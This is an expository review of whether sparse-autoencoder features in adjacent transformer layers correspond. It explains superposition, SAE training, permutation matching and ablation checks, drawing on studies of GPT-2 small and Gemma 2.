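# Do the sparse features found in successive neural network layers align?

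## Sparse dictionaries, layers and what it means for them to align

A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions that researchers use to describe the internal state of a neural network. The state at each point in the computation is a long row of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A sparse dictionary rebuilds that row by adding together a few of the thousands of entries in its list. Many entries respond to something recognisable, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" among the early finds. Sparse dictionaries are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output. Language models have many layers in sequence, and researchers usually fit a separate dictionary to each. Whether the dictionaries of neighbouring layers contain the same entries depends a good deal on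 what counts as the same.

### The activation vector and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a fixed-length vector, called the activation vector, for each token position. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model that interpretability researchers often use, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately, transforms the result.

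Both modules add their output to the vector. They do not replace it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step and the formula leaves out normalisation. Applying the formula layer after layer shows that $h_\ell$ equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that every module up to layer $\ell$ has added. This running sum is the residual stream. If layer 3 adds some direction to it, the direction is still there at layer 4 and at layer 10, unless a later module adds its negative or buries it under larger additions.

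One can check how much the stream changes from layer to layer with cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) computed it between the activation vectors of adjacent layers over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's average vector. They found that adjacent layers resemble each other more in larger models, which is a reason to expect neighbouring dictionaries to share items. But in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) point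 out that early layers tend to represent low-level properties, such as the letter a word starts with, and later layers more abstract ones. This is a reason to expect the dictionaries to differ.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to read an activation vector would be one number at a time, but this fails in the residual stream because the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its coordinates special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that applying an invertible linear transformation to such a vector, and the inverse to the weights that read it, gives a network that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates. Inside an MLP, however, the coordinates are special because the activation function acts on each one separately. These coordinates are the neurons, and some of them track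 one recognisable thing.

Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The coordinates of the residual stream are no easier to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the coordinate that best represents apostrophes carries different information at different strengths. By contrast, one item in their learned dictionary fired mostly on apostrophes, and removing it from the stream mainly made the network less likely to predict a following "s".

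The leading explanation of why neurons mix features is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more features than its vector has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network is assumed to represent, whether or not any method has found it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with cat and car, which are two features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. They trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all five features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

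Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.31, and when one feature is active, its two neighbours appear slightly active too. The two far corners read about −0.81. A nonlinearity that discards negative values removes the far readings, and a small negative offset can suppress the near ones, provided that few features are active at once. When many are active, the false readings add up, which is why superposition works well only for features that are rarely present. It works much better in higher dimensions, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

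*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model with features of equal importance. The feature directions can stay orthogonal as long as the network represents no more features than there are dimensions. Beyond that point they must overlap, and the network may still leave out some features before it represents them all. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

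### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition holds, the features are directions that no single coordinate reveals, and finding them becomes an old problem from signal processing. Given many vectors, find a list of directions such that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it with a network that has one hidden layer. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, it computes

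$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The hidden vector $z$ has $F$ entries, usually many more than $d$. For Pythia-70M, where $d = 512$, Lawson and colleagues tried values of $F$ from 512 to 131,072. Each entry belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary that is a candidate for a feature. Many papers call latents "features" too. Row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, the vector used to detect it in an activation. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues constrained the two directions to be the same. SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights let them differ, so a comparison of directions has to specify which it uses.

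Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations in $z$, which pushes most of the activations to zero. Training could reduce this penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so researchers commonly fix the decoder directions at length one.

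The activation function $\sigma$ determines which latents fire. Suppose four latents receive the values 0.3, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the first three. TopK keeps the $k$ largest, so with $k=1$ only the second latent fires. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and passes its value on unchanged if it exceeds that threshold. With all thresholds at 0.5, the second and third latents fire. TopK also directly sets L0, the average number of latents active on one token, so it needs no penalty on activation size. The penalty in the formula above lowers activations even when a feature is plainly present, a side effect that Barez and colleagues describe as shrinkage.

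Researchers ask whether dictionaries from different layers align because they have no list of the true features against which to check an SAE. A low loss shows that the latents are good enough to rebuild the activations, but many different dictionaries might do that equally well. Doubts about SAEs have also grown since simple baselines outperformed them at detecting and steering known concepts. Peng and colleagues review these results but argue that SAEs remain good at discovering unknown concepts. Agreement between layers could be indirect evidence that a feature is real. Two SAEs fitted separately to two layers share no weights, so a direction found in both is less likely to be an accident of one training run and more likely to be something the network uses. But SAEs with different random starting points disagree even when trained on the same layer, and a match between layers may reflect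 mere copying, since the residual stream carries most of what one layer held into the next.

### Latents come in no particular order

Comparing two layers first requires deciding which latents to pair. Latents cannot be matched by index, because their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two rows of the encoder, along with the matching encoder bias entries and decoder columns, leaves the SAE's reconstructions and loss unchanged. Even an SAE that recovered the true features perfectly would recover them only up to order and scale.

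Take two dictionaries with two latents each, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in layer A, and (0, 1) and (0.96, 0.28) in layer B. All four vectors have length one, so their cosines are simply their dot products:

| | B1 = (0, 1) | B2 = (0.96, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| **A1 = (1, 0)** | 0 | 0.96 |
| **A2 = (0, 1)** | 1 | 0.28 |

Comparing latents by index uses the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the cosines are 0 and 0.28. Their average is 0.14, so the dictionaries seem to have almost nothing in common. Swapping the two latents of layer B pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which raises the cosines to 0.96 and 1, with an average of 0.98. One direction is identical in the two layers, and the other has turned by about 16 degrees. Squared distance supports the same conclusion, since it falls from 2 and 1.44 to 0.08 and 0. For unit vectors, squared distance always equals $2 -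 2\cos(u,v)$, so the two measures can disagree only when lengths differ.

Real dictionaries show the same effect. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) compared SAEs from successive layers of Google's Gemma 2 model and found high error in every set of SAE weights when the latents were not reordered. Thousands of latents have far too many possible orders to try them all, so Balagansky and colleagues search with a standard algorithm for one-to-one assignment.

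Reordering removes only the mismatch that comes from numbering. The remaining 16 degrees might come from the network or from the training of either SAE. A cosine of 0.96 is not impressive in two dimensions, where chance often produces high cosines. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the best of ten thousand random candidates would still be below 0.2. The realistic baseline is higher because activation vectors fill their space unevenly, but a cosine of 0.96 would be hard to get by chance.

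### Four senses of alignment

The example used one test, that of direction. Researchers have at least four relations in mind when they call latents in different layers aligned.

Two latents may point in the same direction. The test compares their decoder directions, encoder directions or both, and uses only the weights of the two SAEs.

Latents in successive layers may align in the sense that they fire on the same tokens. To measure this, researchers run the network on a large body of text and record when each latent is active, without comparing the latents' directions.

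A single latent may be active at several layers. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on activation vectors from all layers, so each latent has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer and doesn't need to be matched across layers. The layers at which each latent is active still have to be measured. A latent can be active at many layers across a corpus but at only one for any given token, so "active at several layers" can mean across the corpus or, more strongly, for the same token.

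Finally, one latent may causally affect another in the next layer. The direct test is to remove the upstream latent's contribution, run the rest of the computation, and see whether the downstream latent changes.

A pair can easily pass one test and fail another. Suppose that latent P in layer 5 and latent Q in layer 6 share the encoder and decoder direction (1, 0), but have JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5 and 3. On a token where the stream has strength 2 along that direction at both layers, P fires and Q does not. P and Q have a cosine of 1, but if most tokens resemble this one, they seldom fire together. Now suppose that P fires on the word "Paris", and the MLP of layer 6 responds to P's direction by adding (0, 1), which a third latent, R, detects. P and R fire on the same tokens, and removing P stops R from firing, but their cosine is 0.

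Two latents can also fire together without one driving the other. For example, one latent might fire on the word "Angeles", while a latent in the next layer fires when attention brings in the information that the previous word was "Los". If "Los" and "Angeles" occur only as a pair in the corpus, the two latents always fire together, but removing the first would not affect the second.

Trained models contain such divergences. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) starts from one influential latent in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. Adjacent layers contain latents with very similar decoder directions, and adding the original latent's decoder direction to the stream at earlier layers steers the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. The paper concludes that these near-copies work by adding the same pattern directly to the stream. Correlation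 also identified latents in more distant layers whose directions differ more. According to the paper, these latents activate the key latent through further computation, so a search by direction would tend to miss them.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tried to measure how often a search by direction misses causal links. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-160M: one on the residual stream after layer 7, one on the output of layer 8's MLP, and one on the stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which a latent from the first SAE and a latent from the second jointly predict a target latent from the third. They tested each triple by deleting the MLP latent's contribution, and called the effect strong if the target moved by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 (14.5%) showed a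 strong effect. In 88.0% of those, the target had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with both of its partners, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4.

Among triples whose MLP latent and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect. In this model, a causal link was therefore much more likely when directions were similar, but dissimilar directions did little to rule one out. The evidence from a second model, Gemma-3-4B, is weaker, because 53.6% of strong triples had both cosines below 0.7 and Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 candidates that their method ranked highest. Their main test removes the MLP latent but leaves the layer-7 latent in place, so by itself it does not show that a latent in layer 7 drives one in layer 8. When they removed layer-7 latents in a smaller run, the MLP latent rose or fell strongly in 91.9% of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs, but this is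 weak evidence about ordinary pairs.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which matches latents between training runs on the image model DINOv2, recommends keeping the number of matched pairs that reach a high decoder cosine separate from the number that pass a test on the network's output. Studies of successive layers have mostly begun with a single test, partly for practical reasons. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) briefly tried cosine similarity on adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, found it less useful on its own, and turned to records of when the latents fire.

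## Comparing when latents fire in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. They used SAEs that Bloom (2024) had released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one per layer, each with 24,576 latents. Bloom had also suggested looking for redundant latents in nearby layers. Each SAE is applied to the residual stream at the input to its layer, so "layer 0" in this study means the embedding, before any attention module or MLP has acted, and "layer 1" means the stream after the first attention module and MLP.

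The researchers ran 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the network and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer, about 600 million pairs for each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers. They could not store all 3 trillion activations, so they kept running totals and computed the similarity scores from those at the end. In the resulting graph, the nodes are latents and each link has a similarity score. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a post about the project, describes such scores as a way to estimate, with little computation, how many features are new in a layer and how many come from earlier ones.

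### Scoring a pair of latents

One of the four scores, Pearson correlation, uses the activation values themselves. If the upstream latent has activation $u_t$ on token $t$, and the downstream latent has activation $v_t$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)(v_t-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t-\bar u)^2\,\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2}},$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages over all tokens. It reaches 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one latent uses much larger numbers than the other.

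The other three scores count firings, so they require a rule for when a latent is active. The largest activation varies widely between latents, so a single cut-off might be above one latent's maximum and below most of another's activations. Balcells and colleagues therefore count a latent as active when it reaches at least 20% of its own maximum, which they measured over 17.5 million tokens.

In an invented example, an upstream latent U has a maximum activation of 10 and a downstream latent D has a maximum of 5. U counts as active at 2 or above, and D at 1 or above.

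| Token | U | D | U active | D active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 10 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Tallinn | 6 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Latvia | 8 | 0 | yes | no |
| Riga | 5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Baltic | 7 | 2 | yes | yes |
| ship | 1.5 | 0 | no | no |
| Skype | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
| the | 0 | 0 | no | no |

U is active on five tokens, D on four, and both on three. At least one of them is active on six.

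- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does: 3/6 = 0.5.
- Sufficiency is the share of the upstream latent's firings on which the downstream latent also fires: 3/5 = 0.6.
- Necessity is the share of the downstream latent's firings on which the upstream latent also fires: 3/4 = 0.75.

If any activation above zero counted, rather than only those that meet the 20% rule, U would be active on all five of D's tokens and necessity would rise to 1.

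Rare latents are also a problem, because a pair that fires together only a few times can have a high correlation by chance. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in the 10 million tokens. Balcells and colleagues recomputed the correlations with 100 million tokens, and they changed by only 0.00019 on average. But most of the correlations are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence that the few high ones, on which the results depend, are stable.

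### Latents that pass through, appear and disappear

A latent passes through if it has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with at least one latent in the next layer. It disappears if the next layer has no such latent, and it appears if the previous layer has none. At this threshold, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. They suggest that the network may build up features in the early layers for later use, then drop them from the residual stream.

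Some latents do pass through many layers. The longest example in the paper concerns panic:

| Layer | Latent | Automatic description | Correlation with its match in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21891 | panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | 19235 | intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2 | 20272 | the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | 18762 | fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | 17895 | urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
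| 5 | 21017 | the concept of panic | 0.96 |

GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions by summarising the tokens that activate each latent most. The descriptions vary more along the chain than the latents' firing does. The chain begins in the embedding, so its first latent probably detects the word itself, and much of the chain may be the residual stream copying that signal forward.

A chain of close matches does not guarantee that its ends match closely. The correlation between two latents is the cosine of the angle between their activation records, after subtracting each record's mean, and these angles can add up along the chain. The five links from layer 0 to layer 5 correspond to angles of about 14, 8, 8, 8 and 11.5 degrees. In the worst case they add up to about 50 degrees, which is a correlation of 0.64. The true correlation between the two ends could be much higher, but the adjacent-layer scores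 do not determine it.

### How much depends on the threshold

Virtually no latents pass through at a similarity threshold of 1, and the number grows as the threshold falls. Below about 0.2, a substantial number of latents have more than ten "very similar" neighbours each, so a match no longer identifies anything like the same latent.

Balcells and colleagues chose the correlation threshold of 0.95 by judgement. Starting at 0.5, an experimenter read the GPT-3.5 descriptions of random pairs with correlations near the threshold and decided whether the two latents in each pair meant the same thing. The experimenter moved the threshold up or down after each decision until the range was narrow. The descriptions are a weak basis for this judgement. A layer-0 latent that fires on "pad" and "pads" had the description "words related to padding or cushioning", while its layer-1 match, with a correlation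 of 0.99, had one about objects with flat surfaces. Such errors make true matches look false and would tend to push the threshold up.

The 0.95 correlation threshold is also strict. For rare latents that fire at roughly constant strength, Pearson correlation is close to the square root of sufficiency times necessity. Suppose an upstream latent fires on 100 tokens and a downstream latent fires on 80 of those tokens and no others. Sufficiency is 0.8 and necessity is 1, so the correlation is about 0.89. Under the 0.95 rule, this counts as one latent disappearing and a new one appearing, although a reader would probably say that the latent had become slightly narrower. To pass, the downstream latent would have to fire on at least 91 of the 100 tokens. Among the sampled pairs, a layer-8 latent for long number sequences and a layer-9 latent for phone numbers have a correlation of 0.82, so they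 count as unrelated under the rule.

The dictionaries also contribute to the mismatch. About 20% of the latents in Bloom's SAEs for layers 0 and 2 never fire, compared with almost none from layer 5 onwards. These dead latents cannot match anything, so they inflate the unmatched share in the early layers if the counts include them. Bloom also used the same sparsity penalty at every layer, although activation vectors get longer with depth, so the penalty favoured sparsity less strongly in the later layers. L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, yet the SAEs explain less of the variance with depth, falling from 99% at layer 0 to 91% at layer 10. Part of the rise to 80% may therefore come from differences between the SAEs. Balcells and colleagues also did not vary the dictionary seed, although Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different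 Features* that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds learn partly different latents.

Comparing decoder directions gives different results for the same 12 SAEs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent as matched if its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.3 with that of some latent in the next layer, about three times the average for random pairs. By this test, 13.2% of layer-0 latents have a match in layer 1, compared with 84.0% of layer-1 latents in layer 2 and 60–70% of latents at later transitions.

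A cosine of 0.3 is a much looser requirement than a correlation of 0.95, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The trends with depth can be compared, and they differ. When latents are matched by direction, the sharpest break comes at the first layer, but when they are matched by firing, the later layers have the most unmatched latents. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of adjacent decoders as a group. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the overlap is 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 at the later transitions. So the first layer seems to rearrange the stream thoroughly. A latent can keep firing on the same tokens through such a change, as the layer-0 panic latent and its match do, but a search by direction could miss the match. Balcells and colleagues cited the possibility of such a shift as a weakness of decoder cosine.

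### AND, OR and specialisation

Necessity and sufficiency can also identify latents that depend on several predecessors. For example, one layer-2 latent is for mentions of Estonia. Two layer-1 latents, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names with a focus on Estonia, each have a necessity of at least 0.999 for it. When the Estonia latent fires, both layer-1 latents almost always fire too, which resembles an AND gate.

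To find OR relationships, Balcells and colleagues looked for high sufficiency. One layer-0 latent responds to organisations with "Life" in their name, and another responds to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". When either fires, a layer-1 latent for "Life" fires at least 99.9% of the time.

High necessity or high sufficiency alone meets only half the requirements for a logic gate. High necessity means that the Estonia latent rarely fires without both predecessors, but the two might often fire together without it. High sufficiency doesn't rule out the "Life" latent also firing when neither of its predecessors does. The approximation also gets worse with more predecessors. If each has a necessity of 0.99, two predecessors must both be active on at least 98% of the downstream latent's firings, but with ten, the minimum for all of them being active falls to 90%.

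To find larger structures in the graph, Balcells and colleagues ran community detection, which groups nodes that have unusually strong links to one another. Many groups are chains with one latent per layer. Others seem to show specialisation. In one, a layer-2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while a layer-4 latent responds to evidence in court. The groups are not always coherent, and one combines the names "Allen" and "Adams".

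This specialisation may be partly due to the SAEs. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an ideal sparse dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is active. An ideal dictionary therefore could not contain both a latent for evidence in general and one for court evidence. Real SAEs only approximate this ideal, but SAEs trained on different layers might learn latents at different levels of detail even if both layers represent the same things.

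### Looking for vanished latents in the reconstruction error

When a latent has no match in the next layer, the network may have dropped the feature, or the next SAE may have failed to learn a latent for it. If the SAE failed to learn one, the feature should appear in its reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the SAE does not rebuild. This is plausible because *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) attributes a large part of SAE error to features that the SAE has not yet learned.

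To test for this, Balcells and colleagues took a token on which a vanished latent was active, ran the next layer, and computed the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ of that layer's SAE. They then projected the error onto the old latent's decoder direction $w$ to measure how much of $w$ it still contained. If the layer-4 latent contributed $4w$ to the stream, layer 5 did not change that contribution, and the layer-5 SAE failed to reconstruct it, the projection would be about 4. Over many tokens, the projection would rise with the latent's activation. They plotted the projection against the activation, found no evidence of this, and concluded that the features probably no longer exist downstream, perhaps because they split or merge with others.

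The result is evidence against the explanation that a direction survives unchanged and the next SAE misses it, but it doesn't show that the feature has gone. The projection of the next SAE's error onto $w$ would be near zero if the layer had erased $w$, but also if $w$ were still in the stream and the SAE rebuilt it from other latents. Bloom's SAEs explain between 91% and 98% of the variance at layers 1 to 11, so little of what the stream contains is left in the error. Projecting the next layer's stream onto $w$ would distinguish the two cases, but it would miss a feature whose direction had changed. The overlap of 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 suggests that many directions do change there.

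The test also used its own definition of a vanished latent, which is one whose necessity is below 0.4 for every latent in the next layer. Suppose a latent for lamb merges into a broader one for farm animals. The broader latent fires on many tokens unrelated to lamb, so necessity is low and the lamb latent counts as vanished, even if the broader latent fires whenever the lamb latent does. If the lamb latent instead splits into two narrower ones, each fires only when the lamb latent did, so necessity is close to 1 and the lamb latent does not count as vanished. Of the two explanations Balcells and colleagues offer, merging therefore fits the latents they tested much better than a clean split.

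### Removing the upstream latent

None of the four scores can show that one latent affects another, so Balcells and colleagues also ran an ablation check. They encoded the stream at one layer with its SAE, set a single latent to zero and decoded the result. They then added back the original reconstruction error so that the SAE's inaccuracy wouldn't disturb the next layer. Finally, they ran the next layer and measured how much the downstream latent's activation changed on average.

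Each ablation needs its own run, so Balcells and colleagues could not test the whole graph. For each similarity score, they divided the range into ten bands and drew ten random pairs of latents from each band at each of the 11 layer transitions. The average effect grew with similarity for all four scores, most weakly for Jaccard. The relation was loose, however, and they call the scores "at least weak indicators" of causal effect.

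Some of the looseness may come from the measurement. The effects were recorded as raw changes in activation, but some latents run on a much larger scale than others, which is why Droste and colleagues measured their effects in standard deviations. Redundancy can also hide a real cause. If both "Life" latents in layer 0 are active on a token, either one may be enough to keep the layer-1 latent firing, so ablating them one at a time would show no effect. A large effect does not necessarily mean that the layer computed anything, because deleting a direction from the residual stream also removes it from the input to the next layer's SAE.

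## Matching dictionary directions one to one in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues built SAE Match, which compares only the SAEs' weights and so doesn't need the large body of text that Balcells and colleagues needed to compare when latents fire. It pairs each latent in one layer's SAE with exactly one latent in another layer's SAE. They applied it to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents each from the public Gemma Scope collection. "Layer 0" here means the stream after the first attention module and MLP, which is "layer 1" in the GPT-2 study.

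### Finding the best pairing

Let $a_i$ be the weights of latent $i$ in layer A, and $b_j$ the weights of latent $j$ in layer B. SAE Match looks for the permutation $\pi$, a reordering of layer B's latents, with the smallest total squared distance between partners:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F}\|a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{F}\|a_i\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{F}\|b_j\|^2-2\sum_{i=1}^{F}a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}.$$

The first two sums on the right are the same for every permutation, so minimising the total squared distance means maximising the total dot product, which equals the total cosine similarity when the vectors have length one.

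A tempting shortcut is to pair the two latents with the highest cosine, set them aside and repeat. These invented cosines show how that can go wrong:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **A2** | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The shortcut pairs A1 with B1 first, which leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives up the best single pair but raises the total to 0.85 + 0.88 = 1.73 and lowers the total squared distance from 1.60 to 0.54.

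This is the linear assignment problem. The textbook example is assigning each worker one job at the lowest total cost. Standard solvers find the exact optimum even for two SAEs of this size, whose table of dot products has more than 250 million entries. Balagansky and colleagues took the approach from earlier work on aligning two neural networks that perform the same function but have their weights in a different order.

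The solver must pair every latent, even when the only available match is poor. If the cosine between A2 and B1 were 0.20 instead of 0.88, the best total would be 1.20, and A2 would be paired with B2 at a cosine of 0.30. The optimal assignment is therefore no evidence that paired latents are similar, and each pair needs a further check.

### Folding the thresholds into the weights

Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, with a learned threshold $\theta$ for each latent. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 get longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them. The decoder directions keep about the same length, so comparing them misses this change of scale. Balagansky and colleagues therefore fold each threshold into the weights. They divide each latent's encoder direction and encoder bias by $\theta$, multiply its decoder direction by $\theta$, and set the threshold to 1.

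Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Take a latent with encoder and decoder direction (1, 0), no bias and a threshold of 2. If the stream has strength 3 along that direction, the latent fires at 3 and adds (3, 0) to the reconstruction. After folding, the encoder direction is (0.5, 0), the decoder direction is (2, 0) and the threshold is 1. The latent now fires at 1.5 and still adds (3, 0). The folded decoder direction has length 2, which is the original threshold below which the latent adds nothing.

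The distance between folded weights depends on both direction and scale. Two latents with the same decoder direction and thresholds of 5 and 20 have a squared distance of 225, while two latents at right angles, both with a threshold of 5, have a squared distance of 50. The solver could still match the first pair, because it maximises the total dot product, but ranking pairs by distance would make that pair the worse match.

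Balagansky and colleagues found that folding before matching gives a lower distance between folded weights than matching first and folding afterwards. This is almost guaranteed, because the first procedure minimises that distance. Two other measures give better evidence for folding. A language model judged matched features to be similar more often with folding, and in the conference version of the paper, they report that folding also made matched features more likely to fire together.

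Laptev and colleagues later found less benefit from folding in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. When they varied the matching procedure for layers 14 and 15, folding made almost no difference to the quality of the permutation, except when the matching also used encoder biases. Folding did help when they fed one layer's activations into the next layer's decoder, where the difference in scale matters directly. The choice of weights seems to matter more. Between layers 19 and 20, decoder weights alone worked about as well as encoder and decoder weights together, while encoder weights alone worked poorly.

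### Judging the pairs from their descriptions

To check whether partners mean the same thing, Balagansky and colleagues used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents. GPT-4o had written the descriptions. A second model, GPT-4o mini, read the descriptions of two partners and rated them 1 (different), 2 (possibly the same) or 3 (the same). Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings. Some partners from layers 19 and 20 look like this, in order of increasing distance between their decoder weights:

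| Latent in layer 19 | Its partner in layer 20 |
|---|---|
| data structures in programming | programming and code structure |
| sports players and their statistics | players' performance statistics |
| health and safety issues | cancer, fraud and medical conditions |
| grammar and linguistic structure | historical events and timelines |
| organisations and research institutions | installation processes and requirements |

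Matched features tend to have similar descriptions only when they are close together. The same trend appears between layers 11 and 12 and between layers 23 and 24. No single distance cut-off would work for all three transitions, because the folded weights, and therefore the distances, grow with depth.

Almost no partners received the rating "same" before about layer 10, and the share rose after that. To see how long similarity lasts, Balagansky and colleagues followed latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 into all later layers. The average rating declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. The run from layer 20 covered only five later layers, since the model ends at layer 25.

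They followed the latents in two ways. One was to solve a new assignment problem between the starting layer and each later layer. The other was to compose the permutations for adjacent layers:

$$P^{(A\to C)}\approx P^{(B\to C)}P^{(A\to B)}.$$

If latent 12 in layer A is matched to latent 7 in layer B, and latent 7 is matched to latent 30 in layer C, composition matches latent 12 to latent 30. One wrong match therefore leads to the wrong latent in the rest of the chain. Composition gave adequate results for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but differed more from the direct assignment when the layers were further apart.

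These ratings are weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. GPT-4o mini rated each pair from short descriptions of the latents, without their activations or the text on which they fire. If a latent responds to several unrelated things, its description may cover just one of them, so two near-identical latents can look different. Different latents can also easily look the same. The instructions gave the top rating to "words related to data labeling and classification" paired with "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format". By that standard, many latents within a single layer would probably match one another, so the rating tests for a shared topic more than for the same feature.

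Rating deliberately mismatched pairs would show how much of the similarity comes from shared topics. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* includes such a control for its test on the network's output. Of 512 matched pairs, 54, 230 and 356 passed in three settings, while none of 4,608 pairs with shuffled partners passed.

Flaws in the descriptions explain at most part of the low ratings in early layers. Balagansky and colleagues also measured how often matched features fire together, which doesn't depend on descriptions. This rate is also lower in early layers, although it doesn't fall to zero.

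### How different sparsity levels create mismatch

The preprint suggested that early-layer latents might be polysemantic, so that a single description misses much of what they respond to. In the conference version, Balagansky and colleagues instead give most weight to a difference between the SAEs themselves. Neuronpedia describes one SAE per layer, and the L0 of those SAEs jumps in the early layers:

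| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 141 | 59 | 125 | 68 | 70 | 69 |

One-to-one matching cannot pair every firing when L0 changes this much between layers. On an average token, 141 latents fire at layer 2 and only 59 at layer 3. Even if every active layer-3 latent had an active partner at layer 2, only 42% of layer-2 firings would coincide with a partner's. The limit from layer 4 to layer 5 is 54%. These limits would apply even if the two layers represented exactly the same features, because L0 depends on how strongly the SAE's training favours sparsity.

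To test this explanation, Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope, which offers several SAEs per layer, to choose a set with more even L0 across layers. With this set, the permutations predicted the next layer's activations better, so part of the early mismatch came from which SAEs Neuronpedia described.

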